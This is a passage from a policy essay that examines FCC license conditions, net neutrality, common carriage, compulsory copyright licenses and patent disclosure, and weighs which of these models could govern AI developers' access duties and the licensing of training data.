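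The FCC failed to sell another part of the spectrum, the D Block, because it carried a heavier duty. The buyer would have had to build a network reaching 99.3 percent of the population within ten years and give police and firefighters priority on it in emergencies. The FCC received one bid, far below the reserve price of $1.33 billion.

### Enforcing the open-platform condition

The condition was more precise than the broadcasters' public interest standard. The Benton Institute's *Verizon Wireless To Pay $1.25 Million To Settle Investigation* quotes its requirement that a licensee "shall not deny, limit, or restrict" its customers' use of the devices and applications they choose. Customers could download applications for tethering, or connecting a laptop to the internet through a phone, and avoid the fee Verizon charged for it. Within three years, Verizon asked Google to disable those applications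 in its app store, according to Free Press (2012), the advocacy group that filed the complaint.

In 2012 Verizon paid $1.25 million to settle. CommLawBlog's *After Settling for $1.25 Million, Does Verizon Still Charge for Tethering* (2012) notes that the company did not admit fault. Verizon usually charged $20 a month for tethering, so a year of fees from about 5,200 customers would have covered the settlement. As with the television stations in Jackson and Univision's soap opera, an outside group brought the complaint. It could succeed because any customer could see that an application was missing.

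The settlement mattered beyond Verizon. FCC commissioner Mignon Clyburn said the agency had written lighter internet rules for mobile carriers in 2010 partly because it expected Verizon to honor the condition (Eggerton, *Verizon Wireless Settles FCC App-Blocking Investigation*).

The rules also forbid Verizon to lock its phones to its own network, but the FCC has since loosened this condition by waiver. In 2019 it let Verizon lock phones for 60 days to combat fraud, and in January 2026 it suspended the duty to unlock them until it adopts an industry-wide rule. The FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026) relied on Verizon's estimate that it lost 784,703 devices to fraud in 2023. Verizon said fraud rose by about 55 percent after it bought the prepaid company TracFone and shortened TracFone's lock from a year to 60 days. Public Knowledge, a consumer group,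 replied that AT&T and T-Mobile lock phones for longer and also report plenty of fraud.

Verizon may well have a real fraud problem, but it bid for the licenses knowing that the duty came with them. If the duty lowered the price, the waiver lets Verizon keep that discount without the burden. A better rule would make a company pay to be released from its duty. Appalachian Wireless, a smaller carrier that leases some of the same spectrum, has already asked the FCC for the same waiver.

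### Why net neutrality ended

Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites for priority. Their survival depended on whether broadband was a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Only telecommunications services are subject to the common-carrier duties in Title II, and the Act doesn't specify which category broadband belongs to.

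The FCC first treated broadband as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court accepted this because the statute was ambiguous. The agency then imposed neutrality rules anyway, but a federal appeals court struck down most of them in 2014, holding that the FCC couldn't treat companies as common carriers while classifying them as something else. So the agency reclassified broadband in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 under a Republican majority and again in 2024 under a Democratic one.

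In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The following January, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati applied that ruling to the 1996 Act, concluded that broadband is an information service, and struck down the 2024 net neutrality rules. A future commission can't easily restore them, because the court's reading doesn't change with the administration. California still enforces its own net neutrality law.

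The C Block condition, which rested on the FCC's power over spectrum licenses, survived all of this. Verizon agreed to it when it bought the licenses, so nobody had to decide what kind of service Verizon was selling. Agencies can waive license conditions, as the FCC did, but they must do so company by company and give reasons. An agency that tried to regulate AI developers as carriers by classifying a chatbot as a telecommunications service would have a much weaker legal case and would almost certainly lose. A duty to provide access to AI models needs a statute, or a contract such as a lease or a grant.

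### AI models as carriers

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the leading case for such a statute in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe the industry as a stack, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models, and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers and also compete in the higher ones, so they can favor their own products or withhold resources from rivals. Narechania and Sitaraman would draw on railroad and utility law to require companies in the concentrated layers to serve customers on neutral terms, and would bar some from owning businesses in neighboring layers.

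AI developers can cut off businesses that depend on their models. In 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a coding tool, had used, after reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. A common carrier could not have done that. But the comparison with telephones is weakest for the models themselves. A Bell customer in 1930 could not switch to another telephone company, whereas several developers now sell models of similar quality, and a business can also run freely downloadable ones on its own machines. The argument from *Munn* is stronger for cloud computing and the most advanced chips, where customers have fewer alternatives.

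*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) raises a constitutional objection. Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media companies remove or demote posts, and defenders of the laws argued that the companies were common carriers. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a company makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to show in a feed like Facebook's, and that a state may not override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers. Justice Alito complained that the majority had ignored the common-carrier argument. Justice Barrett agreed with the majority but wondered whether the protection would hold if a company left the decisions to an AI tool.

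A chatbot composes its answers, so it resembles an edited feed more than a telephone line. A law requiring a developer to remove its model's guardrails, or to make the model answer every lawful question, would conflict with *Moody*. A law requiring the developer to sell the same model, with the same guardrails, to its competitors' customers would be much easier to defend, because it would regulate who may buy the model without changing its answers. Usage terms are harder to classify because they can restrict both who may buy a model and what it will do. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude because of what the model would be used for. A strict common-carrier duty would have settled that dispute in the Pentagon's favor.

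### A duty to serve and a duty to refuse

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead of selling it to the general public, Anthropic gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Treating every customer alike would have meant selling the model to everyone, including attackers, or to no one.

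Common carriage law requires American railroads to carry chlorine, which can kill thousands of people if a tank car ruptures. In 2009 their regulator told Union Pacific that it could not refuse shipments merely because it thought them too risky. Safety agencies decide how to package the chemical and which routes the trains may take, so a railroad that must serve every shipper doesn't have to judge the danger alone. No agency yet has comparable rules for AI models that can break into computers, so a developer that had to serve everyone would have to make those judgments itself.

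Leaving all the judgment to developers has its own risk, because a company can pass off a commercial refusal as a safety measure. AT&T justified its ban on the Hush-A-Phone as a way to protect the quality of telephone service. A developer could keep a powerful model from a competitor and cite cybersecurity, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

The 1934 Act forbids only unreasonable discrimination. A statute for AI could follow the same approach and let a developer refuse customers on safety grounds if it published its criteria, tied them to capabilities it had tested, and applied them equally to its affiliates and rivals. A security researcher who met the criteria and was still denied access could appeal to an outside body. To protect against misuse, the criteria could cover identity checks and past conduct, but not whether the applicant also buys from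 a competitor.

Such a law would also have to specify whether developers remain liable for what their customers do. Telephone companies generally aren't liable for crimes that callers plan, which is reasonable because the companies can't choose their callers. A developer forced to accept customers would ask for similar protection, but that protection would give it less reason to screen the customers it could still refuse.

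Developers could avoid even a well-drafted access duty. Carrier status has traditionally applied to companies that offer their service to the public at large, and a company that negotiates with each customer separately can escape it. A developer might therefore sell its best model only through private contracts, or keep it for its own use. To cover private contracts, the duty would have to apply to any model above a certain capability level that a developer sells to anyone outside the company, though it still couldn't cover a model the developer never sells.

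## Compulsory licenses, from piano rolls to AI training data

A compulsory license lets anyone use a protected work without the owner's consent, on terms and at a price set by law. The owner, much like a common carrier, has a right to payment but no right to choose customers. Congress created the first compulsory license in federal copyright law in 1909, for music on player-piano rolls. Governments are now considering compulsory licenses for the books, articles and pictures that developers use to train AI models.

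### Two cents a roll

A player piano plays itself from a roll of punched paper. By 1900 companies were selling rolls of popular songs without paying the composers, and in *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the companies owed them nothing. Copyright covered copies, and the Court thought a copy had to be something a person could read. The same reasoning applied to phonograph records.

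The law professor Harry Henn traced the dispute in a study for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). The composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained to Congress that makers of rolls and records used their work without paying them. But the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of rolls, had signed contracts with more than 80 music publishers that gave it the exclusive right, for decades, to put their songs on rolls. In exchange, Aeolian paid for the *White-Smith* lawsuit, hoping the Supreme Court would give composers control over rolls. Aeolian would then have held most of the permissions its competitors needed. The lawsuit failed, but a new statute could have given Aeolian the same advantage, and Aeolian and the publishers soon had a second version of their contracts that would apply if Congress passed one.

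Rival manufacturers told Congress that they would pay composers as long as every manufacturer could use the music. The 1909 Act followed that idea. It gave composers control over recordings of their music, but "as a condition" of that control, once a composer had recorded a song or let someone else record it, anyone could record it for two cents a copy. The manufacturers' lawyer and the chairman of the American Bar Association's copyright committee both argued that this arrangement was constitutional because Congress was creating a new right and could attach terms to it without taking anything away.

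The Act prevented exclusive deals, but a composer could still keep a song off records entirely, because the license began only with the first recording.

The duties on manufacturers were easy to check. A company that relied on the license had to notify the composer by registered mail. If the composer asked, it had to report under oath each month how many copies it had made. Royalties for each month were due on the 20th of the next. If a company didn't pay, a court could award up to three times the unpaid sum in addition to the sum itself.

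The treasurer of the White-Smith company thought that rivals had greatly exaggerated Aeolian's threat to the industry, and he regretted that Aeolian hadn't come to the hearings to answer them. But the House committee had copies of some of the contracts, and exclusive rights from 80 publishers seem reason enough to worry.

Setting the royalty at a flat two cents was a worse mistake. Two cents was then about 5 percent of what a manufacturer charged, and an earlier bill would have set the royalty at 5 percent instead. The rate stayed at two cents until a new copyright act took effect in 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. Composers couldn't bargain for more because a record company could always use the license, so two cents became the most that anyone paid.

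The new act raised the rate to 2.75 cents and required a tribunal to adjust it periodically. Even so, the rate for records and downloads stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022.

### A blanket license for streaming

The 1909 system licensed songs one at a time. A streaming service with tens of millions of recordings had to find and notify the owner of every song. Services often failed to do this, streamed the songs anyway and set the royalties aside. Songwriters could sue for up to $150,000 a song if the infringement was willful. In the last days of 2017, one publisher, Wixen, sued Spotify for $1.6 billion.

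The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced the song-by-song procedure for streaming services with a blanket license, which has covered every song since January 2021. A nonprofit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, collects the royalties and pays the owners. Each service must report monthly which recordings it streamed, how often, and whatever it knows about who wrote the songs. The services also pay the collective's running costs. The collective can audit them, and a service that ignores a default notice for 60 days loses the license.

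The Act also limited what owners could recover for past use of their songs. If a service had made a good-faith effort to find owners and then gave the collective the money it still held, an owner who sued after the end of 2017 could recover only the unpaid royalties. In February 2021 The MLC (2021) announced that 20 services had transferred $424,384,787, along with reports of the songs the money was for. Billboard's *MLC Receives Over $424M Unmatched Black Box Streaming Royalties* reported that Apple transferred over $163 million and Spotify over $152 million.

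This protection cost the services little because they already owed the $424 million. The duty added only the cost of preparing the reports, and in return the services escaped damages that could have run to billions. Songwriters had to give up those larger claims, but they gained a system that could pay them and a public database where they could look up their songs.

Streaming royalties depend mostly on a service's revenue, which avoids the problem of a rate frozen at two cents but leads to disputes over what counts as revenue. In 2024 Spotify began to treat its premium subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which reduced the revenue on which it calculated songwriters' royalties, and the collective sued.

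### The decree that opened Bell's patents

Governments have also forced companies to license patents. The 1956 decree that ended the Justice Department's suit let AT&T keep Western Electric, which the department had wanted to split off. In return, AT&T had to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents royalty-free and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used citations to estimate how much other inventors built on the Bell patents. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They matched each Bell patent with patents from other companies that were identical in features such as age, technology and earlier citations, then compared how often later inventors cited the two groups.

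Citations to the Bell patents rose after the decree and stayed higher. An earlier version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), estimated the increase at 17 percent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it. All of the increase came from outside telecommunications.

The study attributes this to AT&T's continued control of the telephone equipment market. A small company could use a Bell patent for free to build a better switch, but it would have had almost nobody to sell it to, because AT&T bought from Western Electric. Electronics and computer companies didn't have that problem.

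That is the most plausible reading, but the decree gave newcomers outside telecommunications both the patents and a promise that AT&T wouldn't compete with them. Some of the increase may have come from the promise, and it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing citations.

A similar order against a leading AI developer would probably help companies in fields where the developer doesn't compete, such as medical imaging, more than it would help rival developers, which also need chips, computing power and customers. Developers protect many of their methods by secrecy rather than patents, so an order covering only patents might release very little.

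### What American courts already allow

A license to train on copyrighted work is valuable to AI developers only to the extent that courts would otherwise forbid the training. American courts haven't settled when they would.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI developers within days of each other. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and that it could buy printed books and scan them. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, which he held was not fair use. Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

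Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who had sued it offered too little evidence of harm. He warned that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it learned from. The authors want to appeal the ruling.

In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, so chatbot developers might still get a different ruling. Authors and news publishers were still pursuing their combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in November.

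Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, was for how it had obtained the books and gave it no right to train on anything in the future, so it isn't a market price for training data. At $20 a copy, buying all the books would have cost less than $10 million. A license to train on a book that a developer has already bought is worth almost nothing under Judge Alsup's ruling, but could be worth a great deal under Judge Chhabria's reasoning.

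The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, predicted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* that some AI training would be fair use and some wouldn't. It released the report in May 2025, before the court rulings of that June. The Office said that noncommercial research that can't reproduce the originals is likely to be fair use, but that copying from pirate sources to produce competing content probably isn't when a license is reasonably available.

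The US Copyright Office found little support for a compulsory license because owners prefer to choose when, how and to whom they license, according to Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025). Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* adds that the Office called such licenses a significant derogation of owners' rights and said Congress should consider them only if the market had clearly failed. For fields where private deals prove unworkable, the Office suggested extended collective licensing, which lets an organization that represents many owners in a field also license nonmembers' works, usually unless they withdraw.

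Waiting for a licensing market to develop makes sense for news archives and music catalogs, where a developer can license a large share of the material through a few dozen contracts. It makes less sense for millions of personal websites and forum posts. A market for those is unlikely to develop, because finding and paying each author would cost more than the text is worth to a developer.

### Europe's exception with an opt-out

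The European Union instead allowed the copying without payment. Its 2019 copyright directive covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. Research organizations and museums may mine for scientific research. Anyone else may do so for any purpose if they have lawful access to the work and the owner hasn't expressly reserved the right. For material online, an owner can reserve it in machine-readable form, such as an instruction to web crawlers.

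The European Union's data-mining exception gives developers the privilege of copying works for free, on the condition that they respect rights holders' reservations. Lawmakers agreed on it more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and whether it covers generative AI is still in dispute. A court in Hamburg let a nonprofit rely on the separate research exception after it copied a photographer's picture while building LAION, a large image dataset. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorized song lyrics, which in the court's view went beyond data mining.

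The EU's AI Act of 2024 added two duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations of rights, and they must publish a summary of the content they used for training. These duties are mandates, since they apply whether or not a company relies on the exception, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and the web domains from which the developer took the most text, so it won't name individual novels and probably won't name individual blogs.

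The opt-out is also hard to use. A writer can reserve the rights on their own website but can't control the websites that copy or quote their work. In DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), an Indian government committee rejected this model for similar reasons. Small creators may not know they can opt out, and they can't tell whether a developer ignored their opt-out. Copies lose the reservation as they spread, and an owner can't take back what a model has already learned.

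The committee is right about small creators, but the opt-out helps large publishers. Once a newspaper reserves its rights, a developer that wants its articles has to negotiate, and the two can agree on a price. The AI Act also aims to prevent developers from avoiding reservations by training outside the EU. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, companies that want to deploy AI systems in the EU have to comply with EU rules on training.

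### Britain's abandoned compromise

In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception close to the EU's. Developers could mine any work whose owner hadn't opted out, and in return they would have to disclose more about what they used. Existing British law allows such copying only for noncommercial research, so the proposal would have given commercial developers a new privilege.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 11,520 responses to the consultation, most of them from the creative industries or individual creators, and most rejected the proposal. Many repeated template letters, so the total is better evidence of how well the creative industries had organized than of public opinion. Developers objected too, some because they thought the opt-out would leave Britain with stricter rules than its competitors.

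In March 2026 the government announced that the exception was no longer its preferred option. It postponed reform until it had better evidence, declined to intervene in the licensing market and promised to work with industry on voluntary good practice for transparency. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) points out that commercial training in Britain therefore still requires a license.

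The government had little bargaining power because most developers don't need British permission to train their models. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, but dropped that claim during the trial because the training had taken place abroad. Developers can also train in Japan, where the law lets them copy works without paying owners or letting them opt out, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owners' interests. A British exception would help developers that want to train in Britain, but few would accept burdensome obligations in return.

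### India's mandatory license

India's proposal is the closest to the 1909 license. The committee convened by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) heard from technology companies, most of which wanted an unconditional exception, and from the content industry, which unanimously wanted voluntary deals. In December 2025 it instead recommended a plan under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and would pay a royalty, and owners could not refuse.

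The plan also borrows from American streaming. A single nonprofit would collect the money, and societies for each kind of work would distribute it. Creators who don't belong to a society could collect if they registered their works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. According to BestMediaInfo's *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6*, the royalty would be a percentage of a company's global revenue, owed only after the company commercialized its model. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the royalty would also cover earlier training.

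Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out. Critics outside the committee also noted a change in the government's position. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* notes that in February 2024 the responsible ministry considered existing law sufficient and expected developers to get permission for commercial uses not covered by the exceptions.

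On July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court denied the news agency ANI's request to block ChatGPT. OpenAI had used ANI's articles for training. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether such training infringes copyright. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training fell within India's fair dealing exception. The ruling concerned only ANI's request for an interim order, and it leaves open whether other kinds of training need a license.

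The judge reasoned partly that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if developers needed licenses from many sources. That is a good argument against case-by-case licensing, but it hardly applies to a single license with a single payment, which the committee designed to solve the same problem. If the ruling stands, though, the Indian government would be charging developers for something they can already do for free. A royalty might still be good policy, but the law would have to make it mandatory, because no developer would pay it voluntarily.

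The proposal has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper, on who owns what AI produces, by February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had still not prepared it.

### What a royalty would cost

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year worldwide from its models, and a law offers it a license to train on all lawfully obtained works for 2 percent of that revenue, or $200 million a year. If courts forbid training without permission, the developer would have to buy licenses one by one and do without some of the data, at a cost of $600 million a year. If courts allow it, the developer would pay nothing. (All these numbers are invented.) Let p be the chance, in the developer's estimate, that courts forbid it. The acceptance formula then becomes:

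V = p × $600 million

C = $200 million

The developer accepts if p is above one third.

| Chance that courts forbid training | Value of the license per year | Gain or loss after the royalty |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $450 million | $250 million gain |
| 33% | $200 million | about zero |
| 10% | $60 million | $140 million loss |

A court ruling that moves the developer from the first row to the last would end a voluntary scheme, and creators would get nothing from it. India's license avoids this by requiring developers to pay and owners to accept payment, so it works like a tax whose proceeds go to creators.

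The revenue on which a royalty is charged matters as much as the rate. If ten countries each charged 2 percent of global revenue, the developer would owe 20 percent. A country that charged only on sales to its own users would avoid this stacking, though it would collect far less. Developers that sell other products can also dispute which revenue counts, as Spotify did with audiobooks. A company that builds its model into a search engine could attribute the advertising revenue to the search engine rather than the model.

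The $200 million must then be divided among the owners. If they had registered 50 million works and each work earned an equal share, that share would be $4 before collection costs. A novelist with five books would get $20 a year, and a news agency with two million articles would get $8 million. Paying by the word or by each work's influence on the model would change the split, but influence is technically difficult to measure. The music collective can pay by use because streaming services record how often they play each song, but AI developers have no equivalent count for books.

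### Objections from creators and developers

Many creators object more to losing control than to the price. An illustrator may not want to help train a program that competes with illustrators, whatever the payment. The Indian committee answers that small creators can't refuse in practice, since they can't detect the copying. That is a reason to give them better information before taking away their right to refuse, but the committee decided against strict disclosure because it thought the burden would slow AI development.

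Congress could take a middle way, based on the 1909 law and absent from the Indian plan, by applying a compulsory license to a work only after its owner had licensed it to an AI developer. A publisher could then keep its archive out of AI altogether, but it couldn't sell one company exclusive access, as the music publishers had done with Aeolian. The drawback is that some publishers would refuse a first deal they might otherwise have made, because it would open the archive to every AI developer at the official price.

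Creators also fear that the official price will be too low, and the history of the two-cent rate supports that fear. A royalty set as a percentage of revenue keeps pace with inflation. Regular review by an independent body also helps, but the 9.1-cent rate lasted 16 years under such a body. A license that expires unless the legislature renews it would force a new negotiation.

The 1909 piano-roll license limited a right that Congress was creating in the same statute, but a compulsory license for AI training would limit rights that authors may already have. Authors could therefore argue that the U.S. government was taking their property. The main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, specifically allows compulsory licenses for recorded music. For other copying, it allows only exceptions for special cases that don't conflict with the normal ways of exploiting a work. As more publishers sell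 training licenses, a compulsory license at a lower price becomes harder to fit within that limit.

Developers argue that licensing fees would shut out all but the richest companies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the U.S. Copyright Office that only those companies could afford to license even a fraction of what a model needs. ASCAP, which licenses music for songwriters, replied that its own licenses suit everyone from the largest streaming services to neighborhood shops. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex suggested sharing revenue without any upfront payment. The creators' side has the better argument, at least when the royalty is a share of revenue, like India's. At a hypothetical 2 percent rate, a startup with $2 million in revenue would owe $40,000, and one with no revenue would owe nothing. The developers' objection is much stronger against negotiated licenses, which require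 lawyers and often large minimum payments.

Some developers object to listing the works they trained on, because the mix of data behind a model is a trade secret. A royalty based on revenue doesn't require that list, since an auditor needs only the company's accounts. But without the list, the collecting body would not know whose work the developer used, so it would have to pay everyone who registered, whether or not their work was used. Giving the list to the collecting body in confidence would protect most of the secret and still let the body divide the money by use.

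### Attaching other duties to a training right

A legislature could ask for more than money in return for a secure right to train. Duties about data are the easiest to justify, because the privilege concerns data. The legislature could require developers to keep a searchable record of their training material and let an outside body inspect it. Authors could then find out whether a model was trained on their work, and safety researchers could check whether the material included instructions for growing dangerous pathogens. A duty to test models for skill at cyberattacks has much less to do with copying books, and the nexus test in *Koontz* shows why a court might be skeptical of it.

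Enforcement could follow the music collective's model of monthly reports, audits and 60 days to fix a default. Losing the license would work differently, though, because a streaming service can take songs down the same day, while a developer can't easily remove a million books from a trained model. The law would have to specify what happens to that model. If it exposed the developer to ordinary copyright suits again, the threat would be only as strong as the claims courts still accepted, and a few more rulings like Judge Alsup's would remove most of the threat.

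## Patents in return for disclosure

A patent lets an inventor stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application date. In return, the inventor must publish a description that would let a skilled person make the invention. A patent owner can usually refuse to license the invention to anyone, unlike a composer under the 1909 music license, who had to accept every customer at two cents a copy. The main exceptions are compulsory licenses, as in the Bell decree, and rights that governments keep in inventions they paid for. A patent also binds people who later come up with the same invention on their own.

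The Patent Act of 1790 already offered up to 14 years of exclusivity in exchange for a description clear enough for a skilled worker to build the invention, so that the public would have the full benefit once the patent expired. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story wrote that an inventor who supplied an obscure description was "defrauding the public of all the consideration" for the monopoly, using the contract-law term for what one side gives the other.

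### Testing a description

The legal test, called enablement, requires the description to explain the invention in "such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a person skilled in the field can make and use it. That person may still have to do some experimenting. In 1846, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a patent on bricks made with coal dust, although brickmakers had to adjust the proportions to suit their clay.

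Patent examiners apply the test first, and they work from documents. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and others, reports that examiners are short of time and often put novelty and obviousness ahead of the quality of the description. Enablement is also hard to judge. Ouellette, who has a doctorate in physics, wrote in a 2013 article for the patent law website IPWatchdog that she would feel comfortable judging it for only a tiny number of inventions.

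Courts examine patents much more closely, but only when somebody challenges one. The leading recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen and Sanofi both sell antibody drugs that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9, and each had an undisputed patent on the antibody in its own drug. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents, which claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on PCSK9 and blocks it. Amgen had identified 26 such antibodies, but its claims potentially covered millions.

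Amgen gave scientists two ways to find the other antibodies it claimed. They could generate a range of antibodies and test which ones bound to the right place and blocked the protein, or they could take an antibody that worked, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones, and test the result. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "the more one claims, the more one must enable," and that Amgen's methods were little more than two "research assignments."

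He relied on much older cases in which broad patent claims had failed. Samuel Morse had tried to patent every use of electric current to print characters at a distance, whatever the machine. William Sawyer and Albon Man made a poor lamp with a conductor of carbonized paper, claimed all fibrous and textile materials, and then sued Thomas Edison for using bamboo.

Amgen warned that a ruling against it would weaken the incentive to make breakthrough inventions. That worry has some basis, since a rival can now look for a slightly different antibody and avoid the patent. But a monopoly on antibodies that Amgen had not yet found would have discouraged others from looking for better ones. The penalty also fit the breach, because Amgen lost the overbroad claims and kept the patent on its actual drug. Enforcement is the weak point, since it took nine years and needed a rival rich enough to litigate,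 and most patents never reach a court.

A written description sometimes isn't enough to let others reproduce an invention. If an inventor finds a soil bacterium that produces an antibiotic, a reader with a perfect description of it still couldn't find the same strain. In 1970 a federal appeals court let inventors solve this problem by depositing such a bacterium in a government collection that would supply samples once the patent issued. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit in a recognized collection counts in every member country, and the collection must keep the sample for at least 30 years. In Europe, an applicant can insist that only independent experts receive samples until the patent office grants the patent.

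### Whether anyone learns from patents

Many scholars doubt that patent disclosures give the public much in return for the exclusive rights it grants. Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, criticizes the legalese and vague language in patents. Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, tested this doubt by surveying nanotechnology researchers, who have many scientific journals to draw on and so less need to learn from patents.

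Of Ouellette's 211 respondents, 64 percent had read patents. Among those who read them for scientific reasons, 60 percent found useful technical information, including recipes that no journal had published. But only 38 percent of the readers thought they could reproduce the inventions from the patents. Some may have been reading outside their specialty, but 38 percent is still low for documents whose legal purpose is to let people make the invention. Ouellette and former colleagues also examined nanotechnology patents and found that many lacked details needed to reproduce the invention.

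Only three respondents seemed to avoid reading patents for fear of the higher damages that courts can impose on people who knowingly infringe. But a researcher with that fear might not admit it in a survey.

Other surveys are more positive. In the European Patent Office's *The role of (patent) information in the innovation process*, 70 percent of the innovators surveyed used patent information. Three quarters of the respondents used the Office's own search products, so the sample probably leaned toward people who already read patents.

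The best evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from a change in American law. The U.S. patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications within 18 months of filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm inventors.

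*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares 316,563 American patent applications from 1998 to 2003 with their "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. Europe had published applications at 18 months since 1977, so the American law changed the publication time only for the American twins. Comparing twins controls for differences in the quality of the inventions.

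After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7 percent more citations from later patents over ten years, and the citations came 25 to 29 percent sooner. Inventors abandoned fewer applications, and near-duplicate inventions became less alike, which suggests that companies were wasting less effort on the same idea. Research spending also rose by 4 percent at companies where the law sped up disclosure by about 16 months more than at others. This last figure is less certain because it comes from comparing different companies.

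The twin estimates are probably conservative, since anyone could already read the European version. They don't quite refute the laureates' argument, however, because the sample contains only inventions with a European application. It therefore leaves out American inventors who gave up foreign protection to keep their applications secret until grant, as Congress allowed.

Publication helps inventors too. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that the same law shortened the wait for licensing deals in biomedicine by about 10 months, because buyers could find inventions earlier. Rantanen argues in *Peripheral Disclosure* that patents also prompt disclosures outside the patent document.

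None of this proves that disclosure alone is worth a 20-year monopoly, and Ouellette doesn't think it needs to be. In her view, governments grant patents to encourage invention, and they require disclosure because they are already granting patents. By that reasoning, a legislature can keep asking for better descriptions of inventions, at least until inventors would rather go without a patent.

### The option of secrecy

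An inventor who doesn't want to disclose an invention in return for a patent can keep it secret and still have legal protection. Trade secret law forbids people to steal a company's confidential information or to use it in breach of a promise. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states could offer this protection even for inventions that a company could have patented.

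Harshaw, a division of the Kewanee company, made synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. It began research in 1949, spent more than $1 million and by 1966 could grow a crystal 17 inches wide, which nobody had done before. Some employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left for a new rival, Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal within eight months. A trial court permanently barred the former employees from using 20 of Harshaw's secrets unless the secrets became public. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that Ohio could not grant a monopoly over inventions that federal law required inventors to patent promptly or not at all.

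The Supreme Court sided with Harshaw by six votes to two. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that inventors who can't get a patent will disclose nothing whether or not the law protects their secrets. Inventors who can get one will almost always want it, he argued, because a patent works as a barrier, while trade secret law works as "a sieve" that doesn't stop competitors from making the same discovery independently or taking the product apart to see how it works. He thought the chance that someone with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy was "remote indeed".

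Justice Marshall agreed with the result but not with that prediction, since a secret can outlast any patent. Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Brennan, objected that Harshaw would get a permanent injunction, while a patent would have protected it for only 17 years, the term at the time. The facts support Marshall, because Harshaw chose secrecy even though Douglas thought it virtually certain that the company could have patented its process. Congress has since made secrecy more attractive. A 2016 law opened the federal courts to civil suits over stolen trade secrets, as IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) explains.

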